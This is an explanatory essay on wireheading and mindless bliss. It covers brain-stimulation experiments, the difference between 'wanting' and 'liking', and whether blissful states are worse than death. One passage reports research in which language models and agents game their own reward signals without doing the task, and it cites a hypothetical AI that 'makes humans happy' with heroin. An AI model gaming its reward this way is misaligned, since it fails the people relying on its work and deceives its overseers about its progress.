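# Wireheading and Mindless Bliss: Whether They Are Worse Than Death, and Whether They Are Suffering Risks

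## What the question asks and which states it is about

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, for example with an electrode or a drug, instead of through ordinary activities such as eating, sex, work or spending time with friends. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of what makes a life good for the person living it, and some writers on humanity's future worry that a whole civilisation could end up that way. Some people would rather die than spend the rest of their lives in artificial pleasure without thought, aims or contact with the world, while others think such a life would be no worse than death and perhaps very good.

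Suppose a woman learns that tomorrow morning a surgeon will connect her brain to a device that will keep her in intense pleasure for the rest of her natural life, say forty years. The device cannot fail, nobody will ever switch it off, and machines will feed her and keep her healthy. Her only alternative is a painless death tonight. Which should she choose, if she thinks only of herself?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart described a milder version in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). He imagined an "electrode operator" who comes home from work, spends the evening passing current through electrodes in the brain, and would not exchange this life for any other. Smart wrote that if we were told we would have to become electrode operators tomorrow, we would not be pleased, even if we knew we would then be perfectly contented. But Smart's operators still work a full day at the office or factory,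 and they stand to lose the wish to write a book or get into a cricket team. The woman stands to lose far more, and her options do not include the ordinary life that Smart's readers would rather keep. What she should choose depends a good deal on what "intense pleasure for the rest of her life" means.

### Five different states

The words "wireheading" and "mindless bliss" cover at least five conditions, and people who argue about them often have different ones in mind.

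- (a) Strong pleasure with the mind otherwise intact. The person feels wonderful and still thinks, remembers, makes plans and cares about other people.
- (b) Mindless bliss: intense conscious pleasure with little or no thought, memory, aim or relationship.
- (c) Mindless contentment: mild conscious satisfaction with equally little other mental life.
- (d) Compulsive stimulation that the person craves but does not enjoy.
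- (e) Contented behaviour with no experience at all. The body lies still and smiles, and nobody feels anything.

Advocates of artificial happiness usually have state (a) in mind. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to end suffering through biotechnology, writes on the website HedWeb of "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". People's moods would still rise and fall with events, and so could still guide what they do, but even the lowest mood would be pleasant. The essay *Wirehead Hedonism* likewise distinguishes feeling blissful from being "blissed-out". The Dalai Lama seems to have seen the difference too. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) repeats a remark in which he volunteers to be the first patient for a riskless electrode that removes negative emotions, provided that it leaves intelligence and the critical mind unimpaired.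 Because of that proviso, the remark does not endorse (b). It does not quite endorse (a) either, since a person can be free of negative emotions without being in constant pleasure.

The best-known thought experiment in this area is also closer to (a) than to (b). Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), as Roger Crisp presents it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, gives a person whatever experiences they find most valuable or enjoyable, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without their knowing that none of it is real. Someone on the machine has thoughts, ambitions and what seem to be friends, but lacks contact with reality. Someone in state (b) does not have even the illusion of writing a novel. A person could refuse the machine because they care about truth, or accept it because the inner life it offers is so rich, and we would learn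 little from either choice about their view of mindless bliss.

Whether (b) is possible depends partly on what pleasure is. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, tended to treat pleasure as a kind of sensation that varies in intensity and duration. On that view, nothing obvious prevents a mind from having the sensation and almost nothing else. Others say that pleasant experiences are those we want to continue. Smart adopts a similar idea from Gilbert Ryle, that people enjoy themselves when their present activity is the one they want and no other activity tempts them away from it. On this view, a mind too empty to want anything could not be in bliss. The woman in the surgeon's chair would have to keep at least one simple desire, for more of the same, which the definition of (b) allows. In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Uriah Kriegel discusses roughly the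 opposite creature, which David Chalmers named a Vulcan. It perceives, remembers and reasons as we do, but nothing ever feels pleasant or unpleasant to it.

The standard example of state (c) comes from Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970). An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he is free from care. His contentment comes from a full stomach and a dry diaper, not ecstasy, so (c) is less appealing than (b) to anyone who puts great weight on intense pleasure.

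The line between (c) and (e) also depends on what "contented" means. On Smart's account, contentment is roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, while pleasure also requires satisfied ones. Complete unconsciousness is therefore a limiting case of contentment, though not of pleasure. A stone, for example, has no unsatisfied desires because it has no desires. If "contented" meant only this, (c) would gradually become (e) as consciousness faded. The two states differ because someone in (c) still feels mildly good.

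State (d) looks like bliss from the outside because the person keeps going back for more. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" a reward, the pull towards it, from "liking" it, the pleasure of having it. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), researchers who studied food reward in rats believed until the late 1980s that the two necessarily went together, but changed their minds because of their own evidence. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* applies the distinction to drugs. As addiction develops, "wanting" grows and liking does not. The same review acknowledges that there is little evidence that liking usually declines. A typical addict therefore probably still gets some pleasure from the drug, and craving without any pleasure is the extreme case.

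Derek Parfit's thought experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves a drug that causes a very strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, going without it causes quite severe suffering, and the supply is free and endless. The question is what reason anyone has to start taking it.

In state (e) nobody is there to benefit. Kriegel asks the reader to suppose that in 24 hours God will turn them into a zombie, a creature that behaves just as they do but has no conscious experience. In compensation, the zombie will live for 900 years, grow rich and achieve many of the reader's life goals. Kriegel expects that most of us would feel cheated. But if the devil then threatened to kill the zombie after a week or two and replace it with a perfect replica, we would not care. Kriegel concludes that a zombie's life is neither good nor bad for the zombie.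 Nagel had similarly observed that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. Neither philosopher ran a survey, but it is hard to think of a self-interested reason to prefer either the coma or immediate death.

The woman in the surgeon's chair faces a hard choice only if the device produces (b) or (c). If it produces (a), she keeps most of what she now values and also feels wonderful, so it would be strange to prefer death. If it produces (d), the promise of pleasure was false. If it produces (e), the result is neither better nor worse for her than death.

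### Where the word comes from, and its other use

The word "wireheading" does not help distinguish these states. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. Its detective investigates the death of an old crewmate, who seems to have starved in a locked apartment while a current ran into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven's wireheads usually die of self-neglect, so in his stories wireheading is more a pleasant way to die than an alternative to death. AISafety.info, a site that explains the risks of AI to newcomers, instead traces the term to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Niven's stories do refer to such experiments, but he coined the word himself.

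Researchers in artificial intelligence have since borrowed the term for something else. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as an AI system manipulating the process that measures its reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. They trained two small language models, using the grade each model gave its own work as its reward. When one of the models summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that agents rewarded for relieving simulated needs similarly finished with the needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the best course at every setting the researchers checked.

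This resembles the human case in that a signal that normally tracks success stops tracking it. But "reward" here is a number that training pushes upwards, and neither experiment gives any reason to think that a high number feels good to anyone. Nor do the results give any reason to ask whether such a system would be better off switched off. Both uses of "wireheading" apply to one scenario that AISafety.info describes, in which a powerful AI is given the goal "make humans happy" and pursues it by pumping people full of heroin. The humans in that scenario are wireheaded, so everything about states (a) to (e) applies to them.

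### What three theories notice in mindless bliss

Well-being is how good or bad a life, or part of one, is for the person who lives it, and philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering make a life good or bad for the person, so for them state (b) contains a great deal of pleasure, no suffering, and nothing else that matters. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. In state (b), nearly everything the woman wanted before the operation will now never happen, though she may have a new desire, for the pleasure to go on, that is fulfilled all day. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. State (b) lacks all of these except pleasure, if pleasure is on the list.

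Which theory favors a state can depend on the state. Parfit's drug, a case of (d), gives a hedonist no reason to take it. It is a problem for the simplest kind of desire theorist, who adds up fulfilled desires over a whole life and so has to count every morning's satisfied craving as a gain. The usual solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. This solution would presumably also count against mindless bliss for anyone who, like Smart's readers, does not want to live that way.

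### Three questions that people run together

"Would it be bad to be a wirehead?" can mean at least three things: whether the state is worse than ordinary life, whether it is worse than death, and whether it contains suffering. Answering yes to the first question doesn't answer the other two, and most of the famous examples are relevant only to the first.

Smart's thought experiment about electrode operators and Nozick's about a machine both compare an artificial life with the one we have. One in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also compares two lives. A soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of a very fulfilling human life, or the life of a barely sentient oyster, with some very low-level pleasure, for as long as it likes. Many people say they would choose the human life no matter how long the oyster would live. The oyster is close to state (c), so this preference suggests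 that (c) is much worse than a good human life. But the soul cannot choose not to be born, so the preference is not evidence that an oyster would be better off dead.

Nagel's injured man illustrates the gap. Nagel calls the injury a severe misfortune for the man, although he does not mind his condition, because of the contrast with the person he was and the person he could be now. Yet Nagel does not pity contented infants in general. He introduces the case as a loss "whose severity approaches that of death", which makes (c) much worse than ordinary life, but he does not call it worse than death.

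Asking whether a state is worse than death means comparing it with no further life at all. The state is worse if it falls below the neutral level, the point at which a stretch of life is neither good nor bad for the person. The clear example is a life of terrible and unending agony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as worse for the person than no life at all. State (b) contains no agony, so anyone who says it is worse than death has to explain how a life can fall below the neutral level without suffering, or argue that something besides the person's well-being should decide the matter.

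Whether a state contains suffering depends on what the person feels, so one can answer the question without a theory of the good life. States (b) and (c) contain no suffering by definition, and in (e) nobody feels anything. State (a) need not contain any either, though an intact mind can presumably still grieve or worry unless the device prevents it. But in (d), Parfit's addict suffers whenever the drug is late, and Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1986 report on a pain patient who used her brain stimulator compulsively, begged her family to limit her access to it, and had frequent attacks of anxiety. Whether there is suffering also matters for whole civilisations, because a suffering risk is by definition a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. However, some suffering does not make a life worse than death, since most people suffer at times and still have reason to live.

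## Whether direct brain stimulation produces lasting pleasure

The surgeon promised the woman forty years of intense pleasure. No surgeon can deliver that today, and the experiments that make it sound possible mostly measured how hard an animal or a patient would work for another burst of current, not how much pleasure the current gave. A rat might work for the current because the current feels wonderful, or because the rat craves it without enjoying it much. If human brains respond in the second way, the device would put the woman in state (d), compulsive craving, and a painless death tonight would look much better by comparison.

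### Rats that worked for current

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect at McGill University in 1953. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), a rat was wandering an open field while a hand-held button sent quarter-second bursts of current into its brain. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. He and Milner then let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever.

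*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening they could look out of, and about five times an hour after that. With a rewarding current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour. Electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, part of a deep brain region that helps control hunger and other drives, often produced 5,000 presses an hour, and one midbrain site produced 7,000. Olds tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats sought the current at 36 of them and avoided it at 11.

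The rats might have been pressing the lever out of some compulsion that came from sitting in a small box, so Olds made hungry rats run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, although they had not yet received any current that day to prompt them. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food.

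These tests show that the rats' behavior wasn't just a tic, since they remembered the current, planned a route to it and endured hardship to get it. But craving could also explain this behavior, since a heroin addict will cross a city and take risks to get the drug.

### Did the rats starve?

Some rats give up food for brain stimulation, but only under particular conditions, despite the common claim that rats will starve to death at the lever. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave thirsty rats one half-hour session a day with two levers, one for brain stimulation and one for water. The rats could drink only during these sessions. After a break, Rossi and Stutz repeated the procedure with food instead of water.

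Eight of the 16 rats almost completely neglected the water for four days and later neglected the food. The other eight went on drinking and eating at a steady rate. The position of the electrode seems to explain the difference. In seven of the eight rats that deprived themselves, it was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that passes through the hypothalamus, and in the eighth it was in an area where fibres from that tract converge. None of the rats that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. But the two groups also differed in how fast they pressed for current when only current was available, so Rossi and Stutz could not separate the effect of the site from the effect of the reward's strength.

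A rat with the right electrode will go without food when it has only half an hour a day to choose between food and current. We can't infer from this what it would do if it could have both all day. The rats could still eat, since they went back to their normal rates when the current lever stopped working.

Rossi and Stutz's next experiment bears more directly on the woman in the surgeon's chair. They had recorded when each rat pressed for current, and now they delivered the same pattern of bursts to its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank no less than usual. Evidently they had skipped meals earlier because they preferred pressing for current, not because the current made them feel full.

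The surgeon's device is more like the playback than the lever, because the woman won't have to do anything to keep the current coming. The rats ignored food when they had the lever, but they ate during the playback. If the current had put them in a bliss so complete that nothing else mattered, one might expect them to ignore food both times. Perhaps a rat can enjoy the current and eat at the same time, but the result fits at least as well with the current driving the rats to press the lever without making them especially happy.

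### "Wanting" without "liking"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have spent decades separating "wanting" from "liking" in experiments. Rats can't report how they feel, so to measure "liking" the researchers squirt sugar water into their mouths and film their faces. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) describes the method. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape and shake their heads when they dislike it. Human babies make many of the same faces. Researchers measure "wanting" by how hard an animal will work for a reward or how much it eats.

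The two measures give different results when researchers change the brain's chemistry. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that people often associate with pleasure, matters much more for "wanting" than for pleasure. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a review that connects this research with psychoanalysis, reports that interfering with dopamine does not change rats' facial reactions to sugar, and that raising dopamine is not enough to make people feel pleasure.

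"Liking" depends on a few small areas called hedonic hotspots. One of them, about one cubic millimetre in size, is in the nucleus accumbens, near the front of the brain. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injecting an opioid drug into this hotspot tripled rats' "liking" reactions to sugar. Injections anywhere in the same part of the accumbens made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, but those outside the hotspot left "liking" unchanged or, in one spot, reduced it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the "liking" circuit as small and fragile and the "wanting" system as large and robust, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

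Brain stimulation can make rats "want" something that hurts them. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, November 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put a metal rod that gave electric shocks into rats' cages. Ordinary rats touched it a few times, kicked bedding over it and then stayed away. For other rats, a laser switched on certain neurons in the amygdala whenever they came within two centimetres of the rod. These rats hovered around it and touched it repeatedly, taking about 14 shocks a day, while ordinary rats took fewer than two. They also climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers turned the laser off, the rats almost stopped touching the rod.

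Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the laser felt good enough to make the shocks worthwhile by letting the rats work for the laser alone, without any shocks. About 60 per cent of them did, and some pressed at very high rates. The rest made no effort to get it, though they had been almost as strongly attracted to the rod. For these rats at least, the pleasure of the laser is a poor explanation of that attraction, and they seem to have wanted something that hurt.

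The classic electrode sites probably belong mostly to the "wanting" system. The medial forebrain bundle, where Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats had their electrodes, is the main route for dopamine fibres to the front of the brain. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that started eating when the current came on also pressed eagerly for that current. A rat would be unlikely to work so hard to feel hungry if hunger were simply unpleasant, so the current may instead make things attractive, including the food and the lever. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rossi and Stutz looked for eating and drinking in response to stimulation in their own rats and found none.

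The rats may still have felt pleasure. The hotspots lie inside the larger "wanting" circuits, and Olds estimated that an electrode fires cells out to at least half a millimetre from its tip, so a well-placed one might reach both. But 5,000 presses an hour is evidence of how much the rats wanted the current, and the rate would be the same whether or not they enjoyed it.

Targeting the hotspots instead might only strengthen existing pleasure. Murata and Berridge injected three different drugs into a newly found hotspot, and each one strengthened rats' reactions to sugar. But in the minutes before the sugar arrived, the drugs alone produced no such reactions. If hotspots only amplify pleasure, mindless bliss would need some steady experience for the device to amplify, perhaps a taste or a feeling of warmth. However, the rats' reactions were facial responses to tastes, and a rat might feel good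 all over without licking its lips.

### What patients reported

Human patients can say what they feel, so reports from a few of them are better evidence on this question than experiments on many rats. But nearly all of these patients were seriously ill, and some of the studies were disreputable.

*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, was the first study of people who could stimulate their own brains. Heath reported on two patients and concluded that patients will stimulate some regions very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". How often a patient stimulates a region is therefore not a reliable measure of pleasure.

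The best evidence on the other side comes from Heath's later work. Moan and Heath's *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972) describes a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly with suicidal depression. He reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence when his septal region, deep in the front of the brain, was stimulated. When the experimenters took the stimulator away, he protested and pleaded for a few more presses. Moan and Heath then used the stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that this involved a prostitute, and describes the study as one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of conversion therapy. The experimenters plainly hoped for a particular result, but theirs are not the only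 reports of pleasure. *Physical Control of the Mind*, by the neuroscientist José Delgado, describes 23 patients with schizophrenia in whom septal stimulation increased alertness, sometimes together with euphoria or pleasure.

The pain patient mentioned earlier for her anxiety and pleas to her family is a much less happy case. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) reports that she was 48 and had an electrode in her right thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals. She discovered that the current produced erotic feelings as well as pain relief. According to the details quoted by Mind Hacks, she kept the device at 75 per cent of its maximum strength and often added short bursts at full power, which aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. At the worst times she did this all day, neglected to wash, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial.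 She also tampered with the device to get more current. During stimulation she became weak and lost feeling on the left side of her body, and her verbal abilities declined.

She apparently enjoyed the stimulation at first. But *The Erotic Button*, a blog post about the case, reports that she called the experience "pleasant discomfort". It also quotes an email from Berridge, who thinks that nobody would volunteer for the electrode based on her description, and that there is therefore a huge gap between how the stimulation felt and how badly she wanted it. She probably felt some pleasure and a great deal of craving, which puts her condition closer to (d) than to (b). The other effects of the current make even that hard to judge.

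Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, in which a man with Parkinson's disease had an electrode in another part of the brain to treat his symptoms. He found that switching it on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, and he grew fond of doing it.

It may matter that he was switching the current on and off. Olds's rats received half a second of stimulation at a time, and even the woman who left her stimulator running kept turning it up in bursts. The surgeon's device would run for forty years without a break. Animals that work to start brain stimulation will often work to stop it too, so we can't assume that a current that feels good in bursts would feel good all day.

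### Whether constant pleasure fades

Even if a surgeon found a site that produced real enjoyment, the brain might adapt until the enjoyment disappeared. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, discusses this problem in *Wireheading Done Right* (2016). Gómez-Emilsson wants to defend wireheading but thinks most ways of attempting it would fail.

One obstacle to lasting pleasure is that people's moods tend to return to a personal set point. Gómez-Emilsson describes a mathematical model in which mood wanders at random but drifts back more strongly the further it gets from the set point. The rate of drift is *k*(*m* − *x*), where *m* is the set point, *x* the present mood and *k* the strength of the pull. If a device adds a constant upward push *u*, the average mood settles where push and pull balance, at *m* + *u*/*k*, and stays there for as long as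 the device runs. In this model, the pleasure fades only if the push weakens, the pull strengthens or the set point falls.

Drugs seem to trigger negative feedback, of which Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes two kinds. First, each use has less effect than the one before. Second, stopping leaves the person feeling the opposite of what they wanted, so too much of a calming drug leads to anxiety and too much of a stimulant leads to low mood. But he claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens avoid both, and that the bliss they produce does not seem to diminish over time.

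The steady rate at which Olds's rats pressed a lever for brain stimulation is weaker evidence of lasting pleasure than it seems, because pressing measures "wanting". Rats given an hour a day pressed at the same rate for months. When Olds let rats press around the clock, one with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, fell asleep, and carried on at the same rate when it woke up. But craving can grow in addiction while enjoyment does not, so the rats could have kept pressing at a steady rate while their pleasure faded.

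Some of Olds's other rats slowed down. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times when it had all 24, so it seemed to have had enough. The septal area is also where the human evidence for enjoyment is best, because Heath's patients reported pleasure when it was stimulated. If people respond as these rats did, that pleasure may not last. But rat and human brains may differ here, and B-19 showed no sign of having had enough.

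Patients can also adapt to direct stimulation. According to *The Erotic Button*, the pain patient's first electrode relieved her pain for six months and then stopped working, and her pain also returned within months after she got a second one. Pain relief is not pleasure, but the case shows that stimulating the brain directly does not guarantee a lasting effect.

Gómez-Emilsson proposes that future genetic engineers, rather than electrodes, make people rotate between three kinds of euphoria. Apart from the practical objections to electrodes, he worries that people who could produce one kind of pleasure at will would get stuck in it, stop learning and be unable to support themselves. "Fast" euphoria is the excitement of exercise, stimulants or anticipation. "Slow" euphoria is the comfort of a hug or an opioid. "Spiritual" euphoria comes from meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs. The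 engineers would rewire the brain so that enjoying one kind temporarily dulled a person's response to it and made the next kind easier to reach. In his example, two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, work with great zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night.

The idea makes clever use of habituation instead of trying to abolish it. By the time one pleasure has faded, another is ready to replace it. But nobody has built such a brain, and it isn't clear that the dulled pleasure would fully recover by the next morning, year after year. The proposal also wouldn't give us mindless bliss, because Link and Leona have jobs, friends and projects, which puts them in state (a).

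A pleasant mood can last. Gómez-Emilsson points out that some people are born with a high set point for mood and enjoy life most of the time, which may be the best reason to think that a brain can feel good for decades. Their pleasure is moderate, though, and they have full mental lives. No rat or patient described here is known to have spent even a week in unbroken, intense enjoyment. Permanent mindless bliss might be impossible for a human brain, or it might only require stimulating a better target than anyone has tried.

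Philosophers can ask whether a life of lasting pleasure from brain stimulation would be worse than death without knowing whether such a life is possible, because the surgeon's device is assumed to work in the thought experiment. Nobody can build Nozick's experience machine either, but people still learn something about their values by deciding whether they would plug in. Anyone who pictures the woman with the ulcerated finger, however, is judging a life of craving, anxiety and illness, and could reasonably dread that life while thinking that real bliss would be very good.

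## How a state can be better or worse than death

We can judge whether forty years of real bliss would be better for the woman than dying tonight by comparing two possible lives, one that ends tonight and one that continues for forty more years. Philosophers use the same kind of comparison to explain why death is bad. Nagel argued that being dead is not a bad condition to be in, and that death is an evil only because it deprives people of the good things that more life would have brought. Shakespeare has been dead far longer than Proust, but death has not so far been worse for him. Bach did get more of the good of being alive than Schubert, because he lived longer. Bradley (2020) suggests in *How Bad Is Death?* that this explanation, called the deprivation account, might be considered the received view of why death is bad for the person who dies.

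### The deprivation account in numbers

The philosopher Fred Feldman turned the idea into a formula, which Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, quotes and criticises. Written as a measure of harm, it is:

harm of an event = value of the life without it − value of the life with it

Feldman imagines dying in an accident on a flight to Europe. If the life that ends on the plane is worth 500 to him, and the life in which he lands safely and enjoys his retirement is worth 1,100, the accident harms him by 1,100 minus 500, or 600. An event is good for a person when this subtraction gives a negative number.

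The formula applies to any event, including the surgeon's device as well as death. Suppose the woman is 40 and has forty years left, and that an ordinary year is worth 5 to her. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions and the position of zero matter. If she dies tonight, she loses 5 × 40 = 200. Suppose a year of wireheading is worth 2, because it is pleasant but lacks most of what she cares about. Forty such years are worth 80, which is 120 less than ordinary life but 80 more than death. Her first forty years cancel out because they are the same in every version of her life.

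The picture changes with the value of a year on the device:

| Value of a year of wireheading | Total over 40 years | Compared with ordinary life | Compared with death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 600 better | 800 better |
| 5 | 200 | equal | 200 better |
| 2 | 80 | 120 worse | 80 better |
| 0 | 0 | 200 worse | equal |
| −1 | −40 | 240 worse | 40 worse |

A figure between 0 and 5 means that a state is worse than ordinary life but better than death. That the woman will have no friends and will never learn anything again is a good reason to put her figure below 5, perhaps far below. Showing that she would be better off dead requires a reason to put it below 0.

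Draper objects that Feldman moves too quickly from "this is worse for me than the alternative" to "this is a terrible misfortune". Failing to find Aladdin's lamp is enormously worse than finding it, but nobody should be upset about that. The same applies to the top row of the table. If bliss were worth 20 a year, everyone without a bliss device would be missing out on as much as Feldman loses in the plane crash, and it would be odd to grieve over that. Draper thinks a loss is a misfortune when, for example, something prevents a person from getting a large benefit they were very likely to get and were hoping for. If the woman was healthy until this week, her forty ordinary years were a benefit of that kind. She could reasonably choose the device over death and still be heartbroken about losing the 120.

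She might also doubt that the device will work as promised, since brain stimulation may produce craving instead of enjoyment. The philosopher John Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, recommends handling such uncertainty with an average weighted by probability. Suppose a year of real bliss is worth 2 and a year of compulsive craving is worth −3, so that forty years are worth 80 or −120. If the chance of craving is one in four, the device is worth 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 120 = 30, and she should still take it. If the chance is above 40 per cent, the average is below zero and death is the better choice.

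### Comparing a life with nothing

The last column of the table may look suspicious, because saying that wireheading is 80 better for the woman than death seems to require knowing how well off she would be when dead. The dead have no level of well-being, not even zero. Epicurus used a similar thought to argue that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist.

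Broome agrees with Epicurus that there is no time at which death harms anyone, but denies that death is therefore harmless. He argues that to harm someone is to make their life worse than it would have been, and that the comparison is between whole lives. Similarly, cutting the last chapter of a book makes the whole book shorter, though no remaining page loses a word. Broome's argument holds even if, as Epicurus believed, only sensations are good or bad. The longer life contains all the sensations of the shorter one plus some more, so it is better if the extra ones are mostly good. Epicurus's own theory of value therefore implies that death normally harms us.

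So the zero in the table is the amount the woman's life gains from years she doesn't live, not her score while she is dead. "Better than death" means that her life as a whole is better with forty years of bliss at the end than without them.

Broome also discusses Lord Nelson's arms, an example that helps to explain why wireheading can seem worse than death even to people who think it feels good. Nelson lost his right arm in the attack on Santa Cruz de Tenerife, because he lived on without it. He didn't lose his left arm when he died at Trafalgar, because he no longer existed to be without it. Similarly, a wireheaded woman goes on existing without her friends, while a dead woman doesn't exist to be without them, so it is easy to feel that only the wireheaded woman has lost something. But a woman would have the same number of years of friendship whether she died or was wireheaded tonight, so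 if wireheading is worse, the missing friendships can't be the whole explanation.

Adding up the years is only one way to value a life. On what Broome calls the average theory, a life is as good as its average moment, whatever its length. Forty years at 5 followed by forty at 2 average 3.5, so the woman would do better to die tonight with an average of 5, even though every year of bliss would be above zero. Someone who cares only about the quality of a life, not its quantity, could defend choosing death on these grounds. But the theory also implies that a person who had enjoyed forty marvellous years at 10 would be better off dead than living another forty years at an ordinary 5, which few people would accept. Broome doesn't decide between the theories, and some philosophers add that the shape of a whole life matters too. If the woman's good is the sum of her years, though, the device is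 better than death exactly when a year on it is worth more than zero.

### Never having existed

The woman exists whichever option she takes, so we can compare her two possible lives. The comparison is harder for someone whom engineers might design for mindless bliss from birth. If the engineers decide not to create her, she never exists, so there is no shorter life of hers to compare with the blissful one.

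Broome and Derek Parfit both deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) set out their reasoning in *The Value of Existence*. Suppose that existing is better for Ann than never existing. Then if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her. But "there would have been no her for it to be worse for", as Broome puts it, so the supposition must be false. Parfit still thinks that causing someone to exist can benefit them. In his view, existing can be good for Ann without being better for her than never existing.

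Suppose existing can't be better or worse for someone than not existing, and one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some particular person. Then a future full of people with excellent lives is no better than a future with the same number of different people living hellish lives, if the difference doesn't affect anyone alive today. Each future person exists in only one of the two futures, so neither future is better for anyone. Broome and Parfit avoid this awkward conclusion because they think an outcome can be better without being better for anybody.

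Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend the comparison between existing and never existing, and reject a step in the argument against it. "Better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs. If Ann exists, all three are there, since a state of affairs can be compared even if it never comes about. So existing can be better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, the relation would not have held, because she would have been missing, but it doesn't follow that it fails to hold when she does exist.

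Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain what it means for existence to be better or worse for someone than nonexistence by imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Ann's interests. The guardian would prefer that Ann exist if her life would have positive well-being, and that she not exist if it would have negative well-being. Existence is better for Ann if one ought to prefer it for her sake. This definition doesn't require assigning a level of well-being to an Ann who doesn't exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that it may be circular, because preferring something "for her sake" might just mean preferring it because it is better for her. They think that even a circular definition can show how the concepts are related.

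The guardian example shows how comparing a state with non-existence can make sense, but it doesn't help us decide whether mindless bliss is better or worse. Before choosing for Ann, the guardian has to know whether forty years of bliss without thought have positive or negative value, and people disagree about that.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, accept the comparison but find it strange that, under this version, the answer can change over time. While parents are still deciding whether to have a child who would have an awful life, it is better for the child never to exist. Once they have irrevocably decided against it, this is no longer better, because there will never be anyone for it to be better for. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore allow that never existing can be better or worse even for people who never exist, provided that we can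 describe the lives they would have had. For example, they say we can talk sensibly about the son Nelson might have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar.

In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Theron Pummer uses a borderline case to argue that never existing can be worse for someone than existing. Suppose that becoming a person is a matter of degree, and that two nearly identical creatures each exist for one second. One is just barely a person and the other just barely isn't. Each would otherwise have had eighty good years. On the deprivation account, the first creature's death is a great loss for a person. If never existing can't be worse for anyone, the end of the second creature is no loss to anyone. Adding more good years can make this gap as large as we like, while the physical difference between the creatures stays tiny. Pummer finds that hard to believe but acknowledges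 that some philosophers don't. Their position is consistent, since many lines in ethics rest on small physical differences.

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, add that the argument from the missing person proves too much, because it would imply that no possible world is better than any other for anyone. Even if nothing can be better or worse for Ann than never existing, the woman in the surgeon's chair exists in both of her possible lives, so this dispute doesn't affect her case.

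### Starting a life and continuing one

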